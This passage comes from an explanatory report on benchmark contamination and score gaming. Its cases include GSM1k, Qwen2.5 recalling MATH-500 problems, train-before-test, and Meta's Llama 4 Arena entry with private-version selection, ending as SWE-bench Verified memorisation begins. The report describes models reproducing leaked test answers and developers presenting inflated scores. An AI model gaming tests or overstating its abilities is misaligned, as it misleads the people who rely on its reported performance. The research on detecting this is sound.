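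Castillo therefore used regression, a statistical method, to separate the difficulty of each pair from the general skill of each company's model. Suppose drawings average 3.5 over all pairs and 3.0 for the pelican on a bicycle. A company whose drawings average 4.0 should score about 3.5 on the pelican on a bicycle. If it scores 4.2, it has an unexplained boost of 0.7. The regression divides this boost into a part for all pelicans, a part for all bicycles and a part for that one combination.

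No company had a statistically significant boost on the combination of pelican and bicycle. The largest estimate was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in eight. On pelicans in general, the estimates ran from −0.11 to +0.14. Of the 21 estimates (three for each company), only Gemini 3.5 Flash's boost of 0.27 on bicycles was significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected to reach that level by chance.

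These results don't rule out a real boost of half a point, even where the estimate is zero. The 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of true values compatible with the data, extend about 0.6 points either side of the estimate on average. A boost of that size would be visible to anyone looking at the pictures. Because the score averages three ratings, a boost of 0.6 could mean that the animal and the vehicle had each improved by 0.9. The intervals are wide because there were only three drawings of the famous pair from each company. Halving their width would take roughly four times as many drawings. The original experiment cost about $80, so a larger one would still be cheap.

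The regression also compares each company with the average of the seven. If all of them had trained for the pelican equally, the pelican-bicycle pair would look easier than it is, and no company would stand out. The pair's low rank is evidence against a large shared boost, though nobody knows where it would have ranked without one.

Some people suspected that models were reproducing a memorised picture, because the pelican always seems to face right. Castillo found that it faced right in all 21 drawings, which was true of no other pair of animal and vehicle. But 81% of all drawings with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans face right, and two other pairs did so in 20 of 21 drawings. Repeated details were also common in other pairs, such as the sun that appeared in every drawing of a flamingo on a boat.

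Another weakness is the reliance on one AI judge, especially because GPT-5.6 Luna is from the same family as one of the models it rated. But a general preference for OpenAI's style would matter little, since it would raise all 48 of OpenAI's scores and leave the differences between them unchanged.

The experiment cannot distinguish a company that trains its model on SVG drawings in general from one that simply has a better model, because all 48 scores rise in both cases. Castillo calls such general training "SVGmaxxing" and says that Google openly does it. This is what the report earlier called training on the test task. Willison (2026) welcomed the study as more diligent than his own occasional spot checks. The study gives his original argument limited support, because it found no company that had clearly trained for the pelican on a bicycle in particular.

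### Rewriting GSM8K

The best-known check of this kind came two years earlier and concerned GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style and called the set GSM1k.

The researchers put much of their effort into matching GSM8K's difficulty. Each human writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and had to write a new one that took that many steps too. The writers used no language models, since a model might have repeated problems from its training. Reviewers checked the drafts, and a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed. The researchers then removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large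 as those in GSM8K, because big numbers are harder for models.

Three checks suggested that GSM1k matched GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K because their training data predated it, scored about the same on both sets.

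Many other models were less accurate on the new problems, by up to 8%. The drop appeared in nearly every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that many of them were mainly gaming GSM8K. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

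The models with large drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size.

The leading models may have held up on the new problems because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve new problems whatever they had seen before. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, the method gets worse at finding leaks as models improve. A model that solves 97% of the new problems can't do more than three percentage points better on the old ones, even if it has memorised every answer.

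### What causes a gap

Zhang and colleagues checked whether leaked questions had caused the drops by measuring the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

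Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model trained on synthetic data, was an exception. It had one of the largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k but assigned the GSM8K test text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that its training passed on the right steps for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models were also exceptions, because they assigned the text a high probability but showed almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data and reported very few GSM8K examples in it.

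A leak therefore doesn't always raise a benchmark score, and other things can inflate it. Zhang and colleagues suggest two possibilities. A developer may collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or it may save many versions of a model during training and release the one with the best benchmark score. Comparing results on old and new problems shows how much a score overstates what a model can do, but it cannot show whether a leak or one of these practices was the cause.

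These results are now dated. The best models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, and few people would choose between current models by their GSM8K scores. The researchers initially kept GSM1k private so that nobody could train on it, and promised to publish it by June 2025.

New models nevertheless continue to reproduce questions from GSM8K. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four recent base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to reproduce 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, with the correct answers. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%.

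ERNIE's ordinary GSM8K score was 91.2%. If every question it had reproduced is counted as wrong, the score falls to 17.2%. That is far too low an estimate of its arithmetic ability, since the model could probably solve many of the leaked problems without having seen them. New problems of the same difficulty would give a fairer estimate, but GSM1k may no longer be suitable if it was published as planned.

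### Problems newer than the model

Commissioning 1,205 problems is slow and expensive, but researchers can instead use questions written after the developer trained the model. In 2025, this approach helped explain a puzzling result with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Several teams had found that reinforcement learning raised the models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when the rewards were random. Random rewards should teach a model nothing, and they improved the scores of Meta's Llama little or not at all.

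Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brought out its ability, or it might have seen the problems before. They showed the models only the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%.

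In the same test on LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after both models came out, neither Qwen nor Llama completed any of the problems. Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. Qwen also did worse on newer problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, completing 20% of those from 2024 and none from 2025.

The comparison with new problems is necessary because some endings are easy to guess, so an exact completion doesn't by itself prove a leak. When the researchers showed 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen still completed about 17% of the problems and Llama 10%.

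Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and up to 20 steps, which no model could have memorised. Training Qwen on these with correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

They attribute the effect of random rewards to a limit in the training algorithm, which restrains updates that change a word's probability by more than 20%. If a word has a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Updates can push the probability back up when it falls too far or back down when it rises too far, and these pushes roughly cancel out. If the probability is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so updates can still push it up after a fall but not down after a rise. Words in a memorised solution tend to have high probabilities, so training strengthens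 them even when the rewards are meaningless.

The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence than the completion test, which used unfinished problems. Long calculations are not equivalent to competition mathematics, and exact answers with many decimals were so rare that the researchers had to give partial credit. The completion test compares similar problems from before and after the models' release, so its results are hard to explain unless the older problems leaked into the training data. They do not suggest that Alibaba intended this, since websites such as GitHub host the old problems with their official solutions. Qwen2.5 also did well on some newer tests, so it had real mathematical ability in addition to memorizing problems.

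Competitions supply new problems every year. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built *MathArena*, a benchmark that tests models on each competition's problems as soon as they are published. They have tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions and found strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024. Competitions are a good source because the organisers check that the problems are original, and nobody has to keep the questions secret afterwards.

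A competition is a new test only for models that came before it. The MathArena leaderboard marks any model released after a competition, since its developer could have trained on the problems. In September 2026, *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still described AIME 2025 as a way to reduce the risk of contamination, but only for models whose training data ended before the competition. By then the problems were 19 months old. Baack and colleagues found that AIME 2025 had also become one of the benchmarks developers advertised most, so within about a year it had changed from a new test to one that developers aimed to score well on.

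Competitions also vary in difficulty from year to year, and an AIME set has only 30 problems, so each one changes a model's score by more than three percentage points. Small differences between scores from two years therefore mean little. Testing on a new competition is also much better at detecting memorised problems than at detecting practice on similar ones. If developers collect every old competition problem and generate variations, as Sutskever believes they do, their models will do better on next year's problems too.

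### Small changes to familiar tasks

Evaluators can also change an existing task slightly. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark, alters 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. It changes the starting code or adds a requirement, such as lower-case file names, and updates the correct solutions to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison for two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

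The researchers take these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points as a sign that the models may be overfitted to the familiar tasks. They may be right, and a later section describes separate evidence that some models recall the answers to coding benchmarks. But their comparison lacks a model known not to have trained on the original tasks. The two models lost similar amounts, as one would also expect if the extra requirements simply made the tasks harder. The GSM1k study used two old models and a group of human volunteers to rule out that explanation.

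A benchmark's designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by creating both versions at the start. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each draw on several kinds of thinking, has a public half and a private half. Across 47 models and settings, the two halves gave almost the same ranking (correlation about 0.97), and no model did unusually well on the public half. Since the benchmark is new, developers have probably had little time to train on it. The more useful result is that the halves are closely matched, so if a later model does much better on the public half, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain it.

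### Giving every model the same practice

Comparing scores on old and new questions does little to detect training on the general type of question. Suppose one company's training data includes half a million arithmetic word problems and another's includes hardly any. The first company's model will do better on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so comparing its two scores will show nothing unusual. Tune-before-test, described earlier, removes that advantage by giving every model the same practice.

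To measure how far newer models led older ones before and after such practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation in its pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same amount of pretraining computation. When all the models received the same training for the tests, θ fell from 19 points on GSM8K and seven on MMLU to about half a point on both, too little to distinguish from zero.

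Models with more pretraining still scored higher after practice, and computation predicted the scores even better than before, so practice had not erased real differences in ability. The researchers also tested the method on a lead they had created themselves by fine-tuning copies of older models. When the copies and originals were then given the same full practice, the copies' lead on GSM8K shrank from 22 points to 0.6.

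To see whether leaked questions could explain the newer models' lead, the researchers ran their MMLU check in reverse on ARC Challenge, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually score both tests without listing the options, and newer models had no real advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so leaks are unlikely to explain the lead. Training on multiple-choice questions from other tests reduced the leads to about one point.

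Before equal practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models, but afterwards all three families performed about equally for a given amount of computation. Progress since November 2023, measured by the best scores at each level of computation, also shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

Ordinary testing is still useful. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, explains that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while rankings after equal practice show which adapts best to a new task.

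### Whether the rankings then agree

If uneven preparation distorts rankings, preparing models equally should make their rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before testing the models on each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set. They call this method train-before-test, and it is the same method that Chen and colleagues call tune-before-test.

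They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares how two benchmarks order every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 under ordinary testing and 0.76 after equal practice. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before practice and 12% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest change highlighted in the paper was for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

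Fine-tuning could have created the agreement instead of uncovering it. To check, the researchers collected text from 2025, newer than all of the models, and measured how well each model predicted it. For base models, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the benchmark ordering seems to reflect differences that already existed between the models. The agreement was much weaker (τ = 0.51) for models that had been through post-training, which tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its benchmark scores.

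This makes a single impressive score less convincing. In these experiments, most of the disagreement between benchmark rankings disappeared once every model had practised, though a model that ranks far higher on one benchmark than on others may still have a special talent. The results do not show that any developer aimed at a particular test, because differences in web data could have the same effect. The models tested all had public weights and at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, and blame the providers for this.

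Practice material can also be hard to find. Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematics datasets. Its score on a 500-problem MATH test set varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

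One proposal is to train the model on the benchmark itself, using the answer to only one question. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the format. The model then tries each of the other questions many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. Changing which question was used in the first step moved the score by less than a point.

Wang and Heckel used it to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions that other researchers had trained further in mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had the same practice, the lead almost vanished, although versions trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model kept an advantage. They conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

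Memorised answers complicate that conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words, and Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards helped it recall the answers. Practising on the test may therefore have let the base model catch up partly by remembering answers. Wang and Heckel found that a model practising on half of the questions did equally well on the other half, but this could also happen if the whole test had leaked. They also saw the lead shrink in Llama models, for which Wu and colleagues found little sign of memorising, so recall is unlikely to explain the whole change.

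## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many private versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, type in any request, read replies from two models and vote for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Memorised answers should be of little help, because users ask new questions every day and there is no answer key to leak. But a developer can tune a model to please the voters. It can also test many versions in private and publish only the one that does best. Both practices came to light around the release of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025.

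### From votes to a ranking

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore gives each model a score, S, using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. The difference between two scores predicts how often model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400)).

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never paired if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

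A score based on few votes is imprecise. Singh, Nan and colleagues calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes when opponents are evenly matched. After 3,000 votes, it is 6.3 points.

Voters also respond to presentation. Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well. The Arena offers an alternative ranking with "style control", which adjusts scores for length and formatting.

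### The launch of Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two downloadable models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost and cited an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The same sentence attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which Meta had not released.

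People who tried the downloadable Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the model on the Arena, even with the instructions Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had once worked at Meta, found the explanation in the wording of the announcement. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, he called the advertised results "fake" and said that Meta had slighted its community by withholding the model behind them. VentureBeat quotes him describing the Arena version as juvenile and full of emojis, but the released one as "quite smart".

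At the same time, an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a Meta researcher, was circulating with a more serious accusation, that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training. VentureBeat described the post as unverified. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, replied that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on outside services that were still setting up the models. In that statement, he did not address the separate version on the Arena.

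Outsiders cannot check the denial. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta describes its training data as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products, which is far too general to show whether the data included a test set. Some of the poor early results did have an innocent cause, but not the one Al-Dahle gave. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, had not accepted multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Once it did, Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

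The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the questions, answers and votes. The experimental model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised to appeal to human voters. The Arena also added the downloadable Maverick to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April. According to AINews, a Meta spokesperson responded that the company often explores several variants of a model.

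Ranks make the difference look larger than it was, because many models on the Arena have nearly the same score. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental model dropped from second place to fifth, still far above the released model's 32nd. Voters therefore seem to have liked something besides its style. The released model was respectable by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th among the 101 models that Epoch's index covered at the time.

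Meta prepared a version of Llama 4 for one leaderboard, where a high ranking would bring it attention. This was targeting, but there was no sign of contamination. Meta disclosed this, but in a phrase that a customer comparing prices would easily have missed.

### "Fudged a little bit"

Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left the company in November 2025 and soon afterwards told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit." He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

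Suppose one version of a model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, while another scores 65% and 75%. A table that reports 80% and 75% contains only real measurements, but no model a customer could use achieves both. In his statement, LeCun admitted to something of this kind, and not only on Chatbot Arena, since he spoke of benchmarks in the plural.

He did not admit that Meta trained on test questions, so his account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial. In the statement as The Decoder reports it, he also did not say which benchmarks and versions were involved, and his only indication of how much the scores changed was "a little bit."

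LeCun had recently said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He also had reasons to be critical, because he considered such models a dead end and was starting his own company. Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* describes his worsening relationship with Meta's leadership. Still, as chief scientist he could well have learned from colleagues what had happened, and the public record supports what he said about the Arena.

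LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Outside the company, distrust lasted until at least April 2026, when Meta introduced its next model, Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reminded readers that the company had been caught manipulating benchmark results, and made its praise conditional on independent tests. Llama 4 itself disappointed many users, which must explain some of the lost trust, and nobody can say how much was due to the scores.

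### Twenty-seven code names

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private models on the Arena before Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and others came from universities and the Allen Institute. They began studying the Arena because Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than those of larger rivals.

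Between January and March 2025, their software entered about 150 contests a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the competing models what they were and who had trained them. This didn't distort the ranking, because the Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. Twenty-seven models, with code names such as "kronus", "polus" and "spider", identified themselves as Meta's. Ten others identified themselves as Google's and seven as Amazon's. A smaller search of the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks found another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43.

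A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. The 27 also include seven models called "unicorn-engine". Some of them named their developer only once or twice, and outsiders don't know how much the seven differed from one another. The count could also be too low, because 14 other private models never named a developer.

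Singh and colleagues did not see the private scores. Their evidence shows that Meta could have picked the best of 27 private versions. It does not show that Meta did so, or that the experimental version was among the models they found.

Other companies probably tested several versions in parallel too. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues infer that Google had several versions ready, since a new model takes more than a week to develop. The pattern resembles the overtaking that Chen and colleagues predict when first place is worth much more than second. The Arena has never hidden that private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside 400 public ones.

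### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Picking the highest of many scores produces an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions each have a true score of 1400. Each measured score is 1400 plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with standard error σ. A single version has a 2.28% chance of coming out at least two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

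1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 0.46,

or almost one in two. To find how far the top score is off on average, let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) the probability of a value below x. The top score is x standard errors too high when one version has that error and the other 26 have smaller ones, so its average excess is

σ × ∫ 27 x φ(x) Φ(x)^26 dx ≈ 2.0 σ.

With 3,000 votes for each version, σ is 6.3 points and the winner's score is about 13 points too high. With only 1,000 votes each, it is 22 points too high. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, √(2 ln N) standard errors for N versions, which overestimates the excess, giving 2.6 standard errors for 27 versions.

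A model with a 13-point advantage wins only 52% of votes against an otherwise equal rival, but the advantage can move it up several places where scores are close. Singh and colleagues tested this on the Arena's image leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

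Private versions normally differ, which makes the gain from choosing the best one larger and mostly not luck. In one example from the paper, the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of 27 beats the average version by about 42. On average, 38 of those points come from voters really preferring the chosen version, and four are luck. Collecting more votes on the chosen version removes the four points but not the 38.

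Those 38 points are real if the score is taken to measure which model Arena voters prefer, and the developer releases that model. They are misleading as a sign of general ability if voters prefer the model for its emojis. If a rival has an equally good set of versions but enters only one, chosen without Arena votes, it will also look 42 points worse than it could have.

Luck of this size is unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd. The main reason must be that Meta's experimental model and the one it released were different products.

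### Who gets the voting data

Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every question Arena users ask that model. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. This imbalance came partly from the number of private versions and partly from how often the Arena chose each model for a contest. One Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of contests on their busiest days in the sample, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. The Arena had also almost stopped using 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Models with downloadable weights were retired more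 often than closed ones, and a retired model receives no more questions.

Past questions are useful for training because users ask some of them again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each with the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena, and used an OpenAI model to judge the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

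| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain does not carry over to tasks outside the Arena. The experiment only partly supports this, because MMLU does not test answers to open-ended requests, and a model that had improved on real users' requests in general would produce much the same results. Training on Arena data is training on the test task in the sense used earlier, and its value to customers depends on how closely their requests resemble those of Arena users. According to Singh and colleagues, these users are often software developers who like puzzles and questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry".

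### The Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the paper. It denied that private testing was an unstated policy, noting that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It said that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for, and that large companies entered more because they built more. In 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere entered its private versions for the study and had never entered any before. They also found no private models from academic laboratories, which suggests that some developers didn't know about the option. Arena promised to say explicitly that everyone may test several versions, a sign that the old wording had not been clear enough.

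The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the size of the advantage. The Arena objected to a claim that private testing could add 100 points, and fairly pointed out that the figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had picked. The main text of the paper now gives about 50 points for 20 versions, though a summary box still gives 100 points for ten. The Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 equally good versions.

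The Arena added that fresh votes soon remove this bias and that any larger gain must come from a better model, which a good benchmark should help developers find. Fresh votes do reduce an excess that came from luck. If the Arena combined 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an excess of 13 points would shrink to about eight, and it would keep shrinking as more votes arrived. But in its second claim the Arena equates "better" with "preferred by Arena voters", which is the point in dispute.

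The Arena replied that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. But the experiment was meant to show that a developer can enter the same model twice and keep the luckier result, and overlapping margins are expected in that case.

The Arena had a stronger case about the 112% gain, which was measured with a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, not human votes. It also objected that open models took part in 40.9% of contests, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But the smaller figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights brings the paper's total to nearly 39%. The Arena defended its uneven choice of models by saying that it shows the best ones more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

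Singh and colleagues did not withdraw their main findings. In their presentation at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, they repeated that developers can raise their scores by choosing the best-scoring of several private versions, even when the versions are identical.

In an earlier reply, which disappointed Willison, the Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. If enforced, that rule stops a company from advertising the score of a model it never ships. But a company can still test 27 versions, release the best-scoring one and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model stating how many versions the company had tried and what they had scored. He would trust the top score more if all the versions had scored well.

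### The rules today

The Arena has since tightened the rule at issue in Meta's entry. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer get a score listed up to two weeks before a model's general release, but the developer must let the public use the model on the site and confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, the Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model. An earlier version from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allowed developers to choose the standing instructions given to a public model during testing. The current policy does not mention this.

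The Arena still allows private testing. Developers may enter several unreleased versions under code names, withdraw any of them, and receive the results and users' conversations privately. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions. Singh and colleagues had suggested a maximum of about three at a time and permanent publication of every score. If a company releases a model it tested privately, the Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. When it replied to the paper, the Arena planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

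The preliminary label addresses luck, but it does not show how many versions a company tried, and the Arena's published data would not help readers find out. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, promised to publish all votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. But any data released on models that never reached the ranking would label them "anonymous". The current policy promises only portions of the data.

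### What exposed the substitution

The affair was much easier to expose because Meta had released the model's weights. Anyone could run the released version of Maverick and compare its answers with those on the Arena, and the Arena could enter it as a separate model without Meta's help. Readers could then see from the published contests what kinds of answers voters had preferred. If Meta had offered Llama 4 only through its own service, it could have run the experimental version there for as long as people were checking.

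Singh and colleagues found the private versions in a less dependable way. Their method relied on the models answering truthfully when asked who had made them, and a developer can easily train a model not to. It also took three months of automated visits to collect information that the Arena already had.

The Arena could have prevented the confusion in April 2025 by requiring Meta to supply the release version before listing a score. It could also have shown beside the entry how many private versions Meta had to choose from. Neither measure would have revealed the wider practice that LeCun described, because the Arena controls only its own leaderboard. Revealing that practice would have required Meta to name the exact version behind every score in its announcement, as it did for the Arena score.

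## SWE-bench Verified: models that remember the answers

Unlike Chatbot Arena, SWE-bench Verified has an answer key that a model can memorise, and all of it is on the public web. For about 18 months, the benchmark was the standard test of how well AI models repair software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that its own model and models from two competitors could recall some of the answers.

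In the meantime, developers quoted good SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched new models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese companies competed for small leads, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*.

### How a repair becomes a test

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss open-source code. A user files a report of a fault, called an issue. Someone proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers accept it. The original SWE-bench contains 2,294 such repairs from 12 projects written in Python.

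For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the repair, and must write its own code change, or patch. The human programmer's patch, known as the gold patch, is the reference answer. Software then tests the model's patch with two sets of tests that the model cannot see. One set failed before the repair and should now pass, while the other passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

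Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that nearly half of the 500 come from Django, a framework for building websites. Most of the repairs are small, so a model has to remember very little to know the answer. The reviewers thought that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and the gold patches for those tasks change five lines on average.

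Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so their discussions, patches and tests had been public for years before the 2025 models were trained. Many of the fixes also remain in later versions of the projects, so training a model on Django's current code exposes it to some of the answers. Deleting every copy of the benchmark file from the training data would not remove those answers. A developer would have to delete Django's code too, and a coding model that can't work with Django would be of little use to customers.

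### Passing tests that should be impossible

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that began with the 138 tasks, out of 500, that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

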